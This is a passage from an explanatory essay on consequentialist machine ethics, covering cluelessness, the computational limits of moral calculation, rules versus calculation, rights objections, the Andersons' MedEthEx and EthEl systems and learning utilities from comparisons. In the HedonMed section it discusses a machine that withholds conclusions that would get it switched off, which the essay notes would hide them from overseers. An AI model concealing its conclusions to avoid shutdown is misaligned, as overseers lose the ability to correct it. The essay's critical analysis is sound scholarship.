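One reply rejects the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consequentialists could borrow the legal idea of a proximate cause. Suppose you give a friend steak knives whose pattern reminds her of something horrible her husband did, so she stabs him. Most people would say that she caused his death and you didn't, because her voluntary act came between your gift and his death. If only proximate consequences count, most of the chain from Richard to Hitler no longer counts. But this departs far from traditional consequentialism, and it excuses too much. A robot that handed Ben's car keys to a drunken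 guest could ignore the crash, since the guest chose to drive.

A more popular reply accepts that we seldom know which act will be best, but says that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. A man who kills his children might be preventing them from becoming mass murderers, but they were at least as likely to do great good, and much more likely to lead ordinary happy lives. Similarly, either delaying the driver or not delaying him might lead to the birth of a tyrant.

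Suppose the repair's foreseeable advantage over the outing is 0.2, and the difference between their unforeseeable effects follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of a million. The repair's expected advantage is still 0.2, but the probability that it will turn out better is only about 50.000008%. Lenman is right that the robot would know almost nothing about which act is in fact best, but the reply is that it still has a reason to choose the repair, because the repair has the higher expected value.

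Lenman had two objections to the claim that unforeseeable effects average zero. The claim seems to require a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Such principles can give different probabilities depending on how we divide up the possibilities. He also thought that the reason left to us, based on the foreseeable effects, would be absurdly weak. Acting on it would be like choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings because one of them would spare a dog a broken leg.

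The second answer is less persuasive than the first. The dog's leg is trivial compared with what is at stake on D-Day, but if the generals had no other basis for choosing between the plans, they might as well choose the one that spares the dog.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) takes up the first answer by separating simple cases from complex ones. The driver's delay is a simple case. For every story in which the delay leads to something good, there is an equally plausible one in which not being delayed does, so it is reasonable to treat the two as equally likely. In complex cases, we have reasons to expect systematic long-term effects, but those reasons conflict and aren't symmetrical. Greaves discusses donations to prevent malaria, which save lives but may also affect the size of later populations, and people disagree about whether such a change is good.

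A company deciding whether to sell a million companion robots would face a complex case. The robots might relieve loneliness but also weaken the habit of visiting elderly relatives. Suppose the foreseeable benefit is 10, and reasonable estimates of the long-term effect run from −50 to +80. The total then lies anywhere from −40 to +90, and the company can't assume that the good and bad long-term effects cancel out. Each robot's choice between an outing and a chair may be simple even though the decision to build the robots isn't.

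### Why exact calculation is out of reach

Even a machine that could predict the value of any course of action may not have time to compare them all. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines a machine with an oracle that reports this value in a single step. The machine needs only n answers to compare n separate actions. But it can also combine actions, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of the actions' separate values. Four actions have 15 combinations, or 64 if their order matters, as it does when a robot has to buy wood before the shop closes. Ten actions have 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 if order matters. Twenty have about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ordered combinations, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 210 years to check them all.

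A real machine has no oracle, so it must work out the probabilities itself. Many programs use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. In Stenseke's version of the trolley problem, a public holiday affects how many operators are on duty, which affects how stressed they are, which affects the chance of a runaway trolley. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists believe that no method can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard. The calculation is fast for simple chains, in which each variable depends only on the one before it, but a designer who simplifies the network for speed may leave out causes that matter.

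Consequences are harder to predict when they depend on other agents. To predict how Ben will react, the robot may need to predict what he expects it to do, which depends on what he thinks it expects of him. If the robot considers four models of other agents at each of four levels of this reasoning, Stenseke calculates that it has to solve 256 planning problems, each of which may be intractable. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, because Ben may see the robot's first move and change the behaviour on which the robot based it. The deeper levels aren't always worth the effort. Stenseke cites experiments on rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which computer agents gained no notable advantage from reasoning beyond the second level.

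When a machine can observe only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best plan is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every such problem, however much time it has.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is correct if a perfect machine must find the best option in every environment. But a household robot with four options might still do well, and Stenseke notes that small problems may cause no trouble. A machine could instead accept plans that are good enough, but someone would then have to decide how far short of the best a plan may fall. If the best plan is worth 100 and the method finds one worth 50, no theorem about computation can determine whether that is acceptable.

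### Choosing what to leave out

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model the choices that a machine faces when it can't calculate everything. They represent the world as a network of individuals, with a link wherever one can directly affect another. U(s) is the welfare in state s, found by adding a value for each individual and each link. The true value of a course of action is then:

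M = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

The sum has infinitely many terms, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. A machine can save effort by merging individuals into groups or by looking less far ahead. Breadth, b, is the number of individuals or groups it distinguishes plus the number of links between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps it looks ahead. The machine maximises a truncated objective, the same sum stopped after step H.

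In Kanwal and colleagues' simplest model, the calculation uses αb + βbHᵖ units of computing resources, where b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants, with p at least 1. The machine has a fixed budget, so more breadth means less depth. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 1,000 units, a breadth of 10 allows a depth of 99, while a breadth of 100 allows a depth of only 9. These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't measure any real system, because Kanwal and colleagues conjecture how resource use grows in general.

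Their example is a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions make people less polarized at once, but cause resentment that spreads slowly. All the scores are negative because U penalises polarization and disagreement:

| Depth | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
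|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A machine with a depth of 2 sanctions the connector, because it stops calculating before the backlash arrives. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the machine merges the connector and the extremists into one group, it can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it calculates.

Kanwal and colleagues say that their framework doesn't argue for any particular moral values. But the result in this example depends on γ, which they set at 0.9 without defending the figure. If γ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, sanctioning the extremists alone would score about −0.25 over an unlimited future and sanctioning the connector too would score about −0.12, so the shallow machine's choice would be correct. Whether a machine is short-sighted in this model therefore depends on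 a value judgment about how much later welfare counts.

In the framework, ethical theories are also ways of saving computation. Act utilitarianism is a strategy of high breadth and moderate depth, and duty-based ethics saves effort by ruling out some actions in advance. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures. Ross would reject the description of his theory, since he didn't think the duty to keep promises was a way to approximate a sum of welfare with less computation.

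### A standard for acts and a method for choosing

Stenseke suggests that his results may make consequentialism more suitable as a theoretical ideal than as a way to make decisions. Most utilitarians would reply that they offer it only as a criterion of rightness and leave the decision procedure open. Mill thought people misunderstood utilitarianism if they took it to require focusing on the world or society at large, and Sidgwick said that the end that makes acts right need not be the one we consciously aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers don't calculate forces before each shot.

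The criterion can even imply that an agent should not use it to make decisions. Card and Smith observe that working out what to do is itself an action, with its own downsides. Suppose the robot could follow a rule of doing whichever task someone asked for first. Following the rule leads to the worse option one time in five, with an average loss of 0.5 each time, so the rule loses 0.1 per choice on average. If a full calculation always found the better option but used up time worth 0.15 to Ada and Ben, the robot should follow the rule.

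A theory can provide a criterion for judging choices even if people do better by not thinking about it when they choose, though critics call such a theory self-refuting. For example, an investor can judge investments by their total return and still do best by buying an index fund without trying to predict returns. The criterion is also useful for comparing procedures for making choices.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives an AI model a choice of this kind, though its standard is agreement rather than total welfare. One prompt tells the model to estimate how much computation it would need to follow simple rules or to simulate what rational bargainers would agree to. The model should then use whichever procedure best combines accuracy with low computation. Making the estimate also takes computation, so at some point the model has to stop comparing procedures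 and use one.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare developed the best-known account of how calculation and rules fit together, which divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple learned principles, such as "keep your promises", and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best, with full attention to the facts and everyone's preferences. They use critical thinking to choose which principles to teach and to decide what to do when principles conflict. Hare judged principles by what would happen if people accepted them, including the mistakes people would make in applying them.

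Hare illustrated the two levels with imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole can't think critically at all and has to rely on intuitions learned from others. He thought we all share the characteristics of both, to different degrees and at different times.

### Whether a faster machine needs fewer rules

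A machine that calculates faster than people might seem closer to the archangel. If people need rules because they are slow, biased and easily tempted, a machine without those faults should make more exceptions to the rules. This is a good argument when speed is the only problem. A robot that can compare a thousand routes to the hospital in a second doesn't need the rule "always take the main road".

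But speed helps little when a machine has to consider combinations of actions. If order doesn't matter, each extra action doubles the number of combinations, so a machine that is a million times faster can consider only about 20 more actions in the same time. If order matters, it can go from ten actions to about fifteen. Speed also doesn't provide missing facts. Unlike the archangel, a robot with a poor model of Ben doesn't know how he feels, so it still reaches the wrong answer however fast it is.

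Considering more options can even make the choice worse. Suppose a robot compares 100 plans that are all worth 1, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 3.5, because it is the one the robot has overestimated most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It does no harm when all the plans are equally good. But if a few of them are dangerous and the robot's estimates for those are especially unreliable, a wider search makes the robot more likely to choose one of them. A rule that excludes such plans from the start protects against this.

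Copies of one program also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of a million robots has a 1% chance of making an error that does 1 unit of harm. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 robots will make one. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance that all million will. The expected harm is 10,000 units in both cases, so correlation alone gives an act utilitarian no reason to prefer rules. Correlation matters because many errors at once often do more harm than the same number spread out over time. One robot that calls an ambulance unnecessarily wastes an hour of a crew's time, but a million robots doing so on the same night would leave nobody to answer real emergencies.

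Another reason for rules is that they make the robot predictable. If the robot has promised to be home at five to help Ben with his medicine, he can plan his day around it. If it stays out whenever it calculates that doing so would produce slightly more good, he has to arrange a backup every day. A perfect calculation would include that burden, but the burden comes from a pattern of behaviour, and each late return seems to add almost nothing to it.

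Ben also has less reason to trust the robot if he knows it will lie whenever a lie adds 0.1 to its total, so he learns less from what it says even when it is telling the truth. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that perfect act utilitarians couldn't rely on one another's promises at all. A promise would give its maker a reason to act only if others expected him to keep it, and they would have no independent reason to expect that. This is probably too pessimistic about people who have already built up expectations, but a new machine has no such history. Rules are also easier to check, since Ben can find out whether the robot lied to him much more easily than whether its forecast of everyone's welfare was reasonable.

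This doesn't show that every machine should follow the same rules. A robot that has predicted accurately for years could reasonably have more freedom over Ada's outings, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. Its record would be a weaker reason to let it decide when to withhold Ben's medicine, because the record would include few similar decisions and a mistake might be irreversible.

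## When the best total violates rights or ignores desert

A robot might follow rules because it could miscalculate, or because Ben needs to be able to rely on it. Many critics of act utilitarianism go further and say some acts are wrong even when the calculation in their favour is correct.

### The transplant and the framed manager

Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, retells their best-known example. A doctor could kill one healthy patient, who is lonely and unhappy, and use his organs to save five others. Suppose each of the five would live another 30 years at +1 a year, and the healthy patient another 30 at +0.5. Killing him gives a total of 150 and sparing him gives 15. The argument then runs as follows:

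1. Killing the healthy patient yields more total welfare than any alternative.
2. So, if act utilitarianism is true, killing him is right.
3. But killing him is wrong.
4. So act utilitarianism is false.

Another standard example is a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* gives a corporate version, in which a company sends a manager to prison for fraud through false testimony, to satisfy the media and raise the share price. If she loses 5,000 units of welfare by going to prison and each of 10,000 shareholders gains one, framing her produces more total welfare. The argument is the same as before, with framing in place of killing.

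The manager can also complain that she doesn't deserve prison. If a guilty manager got the same sentence, and everyone's beliefs and all the effects were the same, each person's welfare would be the same in both cases. The totals would then be equal, and an act utilitarian would have to judge the two convictions alike. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, make the general point that what people deserve depends on their past behaviour, not on the future consequences of treating them in some way. A utilitarian can still care about guilt, because guilty people may be more likely to offend again. But if neither manager would commit fraud in the future, guilt by itself makes no difference to the utilitarian's judgment.

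### Denying the facts or the verdict

Some utilitarians deny the first step, because real doctors can't be sure that the transplants will work or that nobody will find out. In the example, killing has an advantage of 135. But suppose there were a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery would frighten 10,000 people away from hospitals, with a loss of 2 for each. The expected loss would then be 200, which is more than 135, so the doctor should spare the patient. Framing the manager is risky too, since the truth about the testimony may come out.

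Critics respond by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. That makes the example less realistic, but it also shows how little protection the patient has, since his life depends on the chance of discovery. That chance could be higher or lower for a machine than for a doctor. A program that runs in thousands of hospitals and records its decisions would probably be caught, though one that could predict everyone's reactions might identify the rare occasion when it wouldn't be.

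Others deny the third step. *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), a blog post defending the theory, argues that the killing strikes us as reckless, and that being told it is for the best predictably doesn't remove our aversion. If so, the aversion is poor evidence about the imaginary case. The post adds that real cases where an act maximizes expected value and still seems repugnant on reflection are much harder to find than most people realise.

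This explains why we might recoil from the killing even if it were right, but not why we should think it is right. Someone who accepts all the stipulations can still object that the doctor is using the patient as a supply of organs, whether or not the doctor is reckless. The post also makes an exception for sadistic mobs, using our intuition about them to conclude that hedonism is false. A defender needs a reason to trust our reaction to the mob but not to the transplant. Smart was less comfortable with the theory's implication that one might have to treat an innocent person unjustly. He admitted that he disliked it and hoped that the occasion would never arise.

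### Counting the violation itself as bad

A utilitarian can also agree that the killing is wrong and revise the theory of the good. Suppose that violating someone's rights is bad in itself by an amount V, on top of any other welfare the victim loses. Killing the patient now scores 150 − V, so the doctor should spare him if V is more than 135. If the violation is bad for the victim, as it could be on an objective list theory of welfare, the revised theory is still act utilitarianism.

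But a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. With fifty recipients instead of five, killing scores 1,500 − V, and a V of 200 no longer protects the patient. An infinite V would protect him, but then even a tiny chance of a violation would outweigh everything else. A larger V can also strengthen the case for killing him. If five people are each about to commit a murder, and the only way to stop them is to kill the patient, then killing him means one violation instead of five.

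The designer could forbid the killing even then by making the value of an outcome depend on who is acting. The doctor would rank a killing that she commits as worse than five that other people commit, while a bystander would rank the five as worse. Philosophers call such values agent-relative. *Objections to Consequentialism* considers them for family ties, where saving my child can be better relative to me and worse relative to you, but it defines consequentialism to exclude any intrinsic concern for constraints such as keeping promises. Other philosophers include these constraints by ranking outcomes so that the acts a theory of duties permits always have the best outcomes, which is called consequentialising the theory.

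A machine following a consequentialised theory still chooses the highest-ranked option, but the theory gives up the single total in which everyone counts equally, so it isn't act utilitarianism. It may not explain much either. Act utilitarianism was supposed to derive verdicts from values, but a designer who decides that the killing is wrong and then sets V high enough to forbid it has done the reverse. She would also get no guidance about a new kind of act until she had decided whether it was wrong. A richer account of the good avoids this problem only if there is an independent reason for its values. There may be an independent reason to think that people are worse off when others control what happens to their bodies, but it is unlikely to establish that V is more than 135.

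### Why the Andersons turned to Ross

Jeremy had shown that the theory was computable, but the Andersons dropped it because it can permit violations of rights. Anderson and colleagues argued that any theory with one absolute principle fails to appreciate how different obligations pull against each other. They preferred Ross's theory, which has seven prima facie duties:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
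- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing good
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- self-improvement.

Act utilitarians add good and harm into one total, so a benefit to five people can outweigh the death of a sixth. Ross separates them and gives more weight to avoiding harm, which explains why the doctor may not kill the patient. The duty of justice, which includes respect for people's rights, protects the manager.

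Several of these duties depend on the past. Anderson and Anderson imagine that you have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today when a friend calls because her car has broken down. She reminds you that you owe her a favour. For Ross, the promise and the favour are reasons in themselves, whichever errand would do more good.

Ross offered only intuition for settling such conflicts, and a machine can't use intuition. People may also have different intuitions or none, and they tend to emphasise the duty that suits them. The Andersons therefore borrowed John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. The method is to generalise from verdicts about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and revise it if it gives the wrong answer. The Andersons had a program do the generalising.

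### What the program learned from four cases

The program, MedEthEx, gives advice on a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning he understands his situation and is free enough from outside pressure and things like irrational fear. If it isn't, accepting scores +1. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy.

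Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases with answers that they took to be the consensus among experts. The values are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
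| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery that could transform his life, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Adding up the values would give the wrong answer in the antibiotic case, where trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2. Weighting the duties wouldn't help. If n, b and a are the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b) and the chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is true only if a is negative, meaning that respecting autonomy counts as bad.

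The program used inductive logic programming instead, a technique that searches for general rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It learned to prefer one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

- Autonomy favours the action by at least 3.
- Nonmaleficence favours it by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
- Beneficence favours it by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
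- Nonmaleficence counts against it by no more than 1, beneficence by no more than 3 and autonomy by no more than 1.

Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. There are 18 possible cases, since harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two. The Andersons report that the principle also gives the right answer in the 14 cases the program hadn't seen.

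Whether weights fail depends on the scoring scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers. Choosing 6 would be a small case of consequentialising, because the only reason to choose it would be that it reproduces the answers the experts had already given.

### EthEl and the missed medicine

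EthEl, the Andersons' eldercare system, uses the same principle to decide when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to tell an overseer that she has refused. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to occur, and similar figures for the benefit. As time passes, EthEl raises the duty values for reminding her and lowers those for keeping quiet.

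*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which criticises EthEl, gives values for reminding an imaginary patient called Edith at three times. It scores silence at +2 for autonomy. Under the learned principle, that would stop EthEl from ever reminding her, because a fully autonomous choice always wins. The table below uses +1 instead, on the assumption that Edith may just have forgotten, and fills in the later values for silence by symmetry:

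| Time | Remind | Keep quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late, with no harm yet | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | Keep quiet |
| Later, with some harm at stake | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Remind |
| Later still, with severe harm at stake | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +1 | Remind |

If the harm rises steadily from 0 to 2 over four hours, nonmaleficence favours a reminder by 1 after the first hour, so EthEl gives the reminder then. If the greatest possible harm is only 1, it waits two hours. These delays seem sensible. But if a medicine provides only a small benefit, beneficence never favours a reminder by more than 2, so EthEl would never remind Edith to take it. This is odd, because someone who had forgotten would probably like to know. The experts' verdicts were about patients who refuse, and patients who forget are different.

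If Edith refuses after a reminder, EthEl uses the principle again to decide whether to notify the overseer. It never notifies the overseer if her refusal is fully autonomous, even if she will die. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) extends the design to a robot that builds a matrix of possible actions from its perceptions and uses a principle to select the ethically preferable one.

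### HedonMed

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* accepts rules like EthEl's as a starting point but argues that a mature machine should have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare. Its imaginary example is HedonMed, an agent that looks for an option with enough happiness and not necessarily the most. (The paper wrongly describes EthEl as choosing by adding up its duty values.)

The paper defines an option as good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. This would forbid the transplant, but also most ordinary choices. On the robot's free afternoon, the outing leaves Ben 0.5 worse off and the repair leaves Ada 0.9 worse off, so neither is good enough. The paper doesn't keep to this definition, since it would let Paul suffer some tolerable pain if Peter needed the medicine to survive. In its last sentence, the paper gives the machine a duty to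 "produce the greatest good", which is maximizing.

Once HedonMed can weigh one person's loss against another's gain, satisficing no longer protects the healthy patient. The paper adds the condition that no informed and reasonable person could reject a right choice. This protects the patient, who could surely reject having his organs taken, but it goes beyond utilitarianism because it depends on what each individual can accept rather than on how much happiness there is.

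HedonMed gives weight to autonomy because people are usually happier when they feel in control, so it would seldom override their decisions. But it could override the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds if the happiness in his extra years of life would outweigh his distress. Under EthEl's principle, his refusal would stand. HedonMed also counts other patients' welfare, while EthEl considers only Edith's.

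HedonMed follows rules when it predicts that it can't finish its calculation in time. These are the rules of thumb that belong to the intuitive level in Hare's theory. The paper's example is a hospice patient who wants morphine and a relative who thinks it will dull his mind and weaken his character. Until someone has assembled and weighed all the facts, he can follow rules such as taking what the doctor prescribes. HedonMed would continue calculating and replace the rule with its own answer once it had one. (The paper contrasts these temporary rules with EthEl's "unchanging" duties, which is unfair to the Andersons, who allow for new duties and revised principles.)

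At first the two machines would give similar answers, because HedonMed would also start with values from experts. Their answers would diverge as HedonMed gathered evidence about what makes patients happy and reached conclusions that doctors found counterintuitive. But the paper says that if HedonMed knew people would find a decision so inhumane that they would switch the machine off, it would have a decisive reason not to return that decision. This is meant to keep HedonMed acceptable to its users, but it would also give the machine a reason to hide its most controversial conclusions from the people best placed to correct them.

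### Whether either machine escapes intuition

Hooker and Kim object that EthEl relies on experts' intuitions, which aren't arguments. They cite evidence that irrelevant features can influence moral intuitions, and doubt that professional ethicists do better than other people. They admit that the review they cite on this point compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They add that the system doesn't work when experts disagree.

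The charge is largely correct. Experts supplied the answers to the training cases, and the Andersons chose the duties and the scale. The program contributed a short principle that fits those answers and that the Andersons believe nobody had stated before. The principle is useful because people can dispute it more easily than a feeling about a case. If experts give different answers to two cases with identical values, the Andersons also know that they have left out a duty or made the scale too coarse. But the method only makes the experts' intuitions more consistent, and consistent intuitions can still be wrong.

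The Andersons say we should probably not let machines act when experts disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not making a choice is itself a choice. If experts disagree about Edith's case and EthEl therefore notifies no one, Edith still misses her medicine. A machine could at least pass the question to a person if there is time.

Hooker and Kim also object that no fixed value for autonomy could protect the framed manager. It would have to be −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 10,000, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This objection doesn't apply to the learned principle, which doesn't add the values, but it does reveal a problem with the scale. Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected in each duty's value, and no value can exceed 2, so beyond some point extra people make no difference.

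Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from consistency. If you lie whenever it is convenient, you must be able to believe that your reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons lied, and they wouldn't, because nobody would believe the lies. This approach rests less on intuition, but someone has to say what your reasons are. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach a meeting with his boss might pass the test if his reason includes the boss, because few drivers are in that position. He fails if his reason is only that he is in a hurry. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true of his reasoning, and a machine would have to work out what that description is.

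HedonMed also relies on intuition. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* admits that HedonMed's initial values come from experts and asks where else anyone could begin. The paper also assumes that happiness is the only good, and hedonists defend that assumption partly by appealing to intuitions. Evidence that overriding patients makes them miserable would change HedonMed's decisions, while EthEl's principle would change only if experts judged some case differently. But no evidence about happiness could lead HedonMed to give a patient's refusal any weight beyond its effect on happiness.

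### A robot with no projects of its own

Some objections to utilitarianism don't depend on rights. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because an impartial theory permits it in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Williams thought that requiring people to justify their deepest commitments in this way attacks their integrity. Susan Wolf similarly argued that someone completely devoted to morality would hardly have a life of their own.

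Grau considers this a powerful objection to utilitarianism for humans but doubts that it has much weight for robots, because their designers largely decide whether they have commitments that could conflict with impartial morality. He suggests that it may even be wrong to give a robot personal projects and then require it to sacrifice them.

The transplant objection is different because it concerns the patient, who loses just as much whether or not the robot that takes his organs has a life of its own. Grau thinks the worry that a utilitarian robot would treat people unjustly has some merit, but that it would be premature to reject such robots in general.

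One of Grau's examples shows how the two kinds of objection can get mixed up. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot can rescue either a man with a 45% chance of survival or a girl with an 11% chance. It rescues the man, who later says that a human being would have known to save the girl. Grau notes that the robot may simply have calculated badly, since the girl probably had more years of happiness ahead of her. Her survival would have to be worth about 4.1 times as much as the man's to make up for the lower odds. But the man seems to object to the calculation itself. If he is complaining about the robot's character, Grau's argument weakens his complaint. Ada would have a different complaint if her own robot let her drown to save a stranger with slightly better odds. She might say that it owed her some loyalty, and the robot's lack of personal projects would not answer that complaint.

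### How people judge machines and their programmers

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) suggest that people will find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. A survey by Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gives some reason to doubt this, though its respondents were members of the public, not ethicists. In August 2025, 1,002 adults in the United States read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. The train will crash and kill all four unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner who is standing there.

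Each participant read one of four versions, which differed in whom they had to judge. They said whether it was permissible to divert the train, or to program the robot to do so, and whether the person or robot they were judging should do it:

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
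| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants didn't judge the robot significantly differently from the repairman, so there was no sign of greater agreement about machines. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to accept the sacrifice. The share who thought the programmed robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower than for the robot in the second version, and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower, both statistically significant differences. The evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than a repairman is weaker, because those differences were smaller and fell at or just short of the usual threshold for significance. Most people still favoured diverting the train in every version.

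Chen and Xie call the resulting question the alignment target problem. Designers could follow the standards that people apply to humans in the same situation, to machines, or to those who program machines, and these standards may conflict. The survey can't settle which standard designers should choose, and it has limits even as a study of opinion. It used one stylised dilemma with yes-or-no answers in a single country, and it didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. The dilemma is also milder than the transplant case, because the miner on the side rail dies as a side effect, whereas the doctor needs the patient's organs. Chen and Xie cite earlier research in which more people thought robots should sacrifice someone as a means than thought humans should.

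The answers don't fit neatly into a utilitarian or a duty-based theory. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it, which is close to Ross's view.

They also suggest that people may be stricter about programming because it turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or because they don't want a machine to make such decisions at all. An act utilitarian could also have a reason to be stricter about the policy. Diverting the train saves three lives on balance when the danger is real, but if the four were never at risk, it kills one person and saves no one. If more than three in four of the robot's alarms would be false, the engineers should not program it to divert the train, even though a repairman who could see that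 the danger was real should pull the lever.

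## Values learned from people instead of written down

Human utilitarians disagree about what is good, but they mostly behave alike. A hedonist looking after Ada would be no more likely than anyone else to kill her painlessly in her sleep, and a believer in the preference view wouldn't drug Ben into wanting a broken chair, even if that produced the higher total. Shulman and colleagues, who listed the "free variables" in consequentialism, think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that disputes about welfare matter little in practice and that a machine could safely follow any of the usual theories.

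pedrochaves, in *Moral Divergence*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, summarizes their reasoning. Moral psychology suggests that people reach most moral verdicts through unconscious intuitions and find justifications afterwards. If so, utilitarians act alike because they share those intuitions, whatever their theories say. A machine with only the explicit theory would have nothing to restrain it when the theory recommended something that people would never do.

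The argument doesn't show that the shared intuitions are correct. Some utilitarians might welcome a machine without them, since intuitions have also led people to ignore the suffering of outsiders. But a designer who is unsure of her theory has good reason to want the restraint these intuitions provide, and she can't write it down if people are unaware of most of it. She could have the machine learn values from people instead. Shulman and colleagues advise caution about this too, because a machine might generalize wrongly from its examples. They recommend using moral psychology to help develop better theories.

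### Learning a utility function from comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on how good something is but fairly easy to say which of two things is better. A program can turn such comparisons into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(x) − U(y)))

where U is the utility that the program is trying to learn. If x and y have equal utility, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The program adjusts the utilities until these probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible.

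Suppose 73 people out of 100 prefer an outing to a card game, and 73 prefer a card game to an astronomy lesson. If we give the card game a score of 0, the outing gets 1 and the lesson −1. Without anyone having been asked to compare the outing with the lesson, the program can now predict that 88 out of 100 would choose the outing.

These utilities have no true zero, so the lesson's −1 doesn't mean the lesson is bad. The gaps between utilities measure how reliably people choose one thing over another, which can be very different from how much better it is for them. If 99 people out of 100 would rather have £11 than £10, the gap in the model is 4.6, more than twice the gap between the outing and the lesson, but an extra pound surely doesn't add that much to anyone's welfare.

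To score things that nobody has compared, a program must learn which features matter. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) studies the case where utility is a weighted sum of features. Suppose, as before, that cards would give Ada 5 units of pleasure and the lesson would give her 2 of pleasure and 4 of knowledge. If she chooses the lesson, her weight on knowledge, relative to pleasure, must be more than 0.75. If she would choose a better card game, worth 6 units of pleasure, over the same lesson, the weight must be less than 1. The paper proves that a program can efficiently learn to predict new answers from such comparisons when the answers contain no noise. It notes that learned utilities have been used in kidney exchange and product recommendation.

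This gives the rate at which Ada trades pleasure for knowledge. The designer of an objective list was missing an exchange rate between the two, but Ada's may not be the right one, because on the objective list view knowledge could be worth more to her than she thinks.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a similar objection to research on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The researchers assumed that respondents decided as utilitarians, and inferred how much utility they attached to different characteristics of the victims. But people may choose out of personal desire or prejudice. If respondents favoured victims who resembled them, the inferred utility of saving those victims would be higher.

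### From pleasantness scores to general moral knowledge

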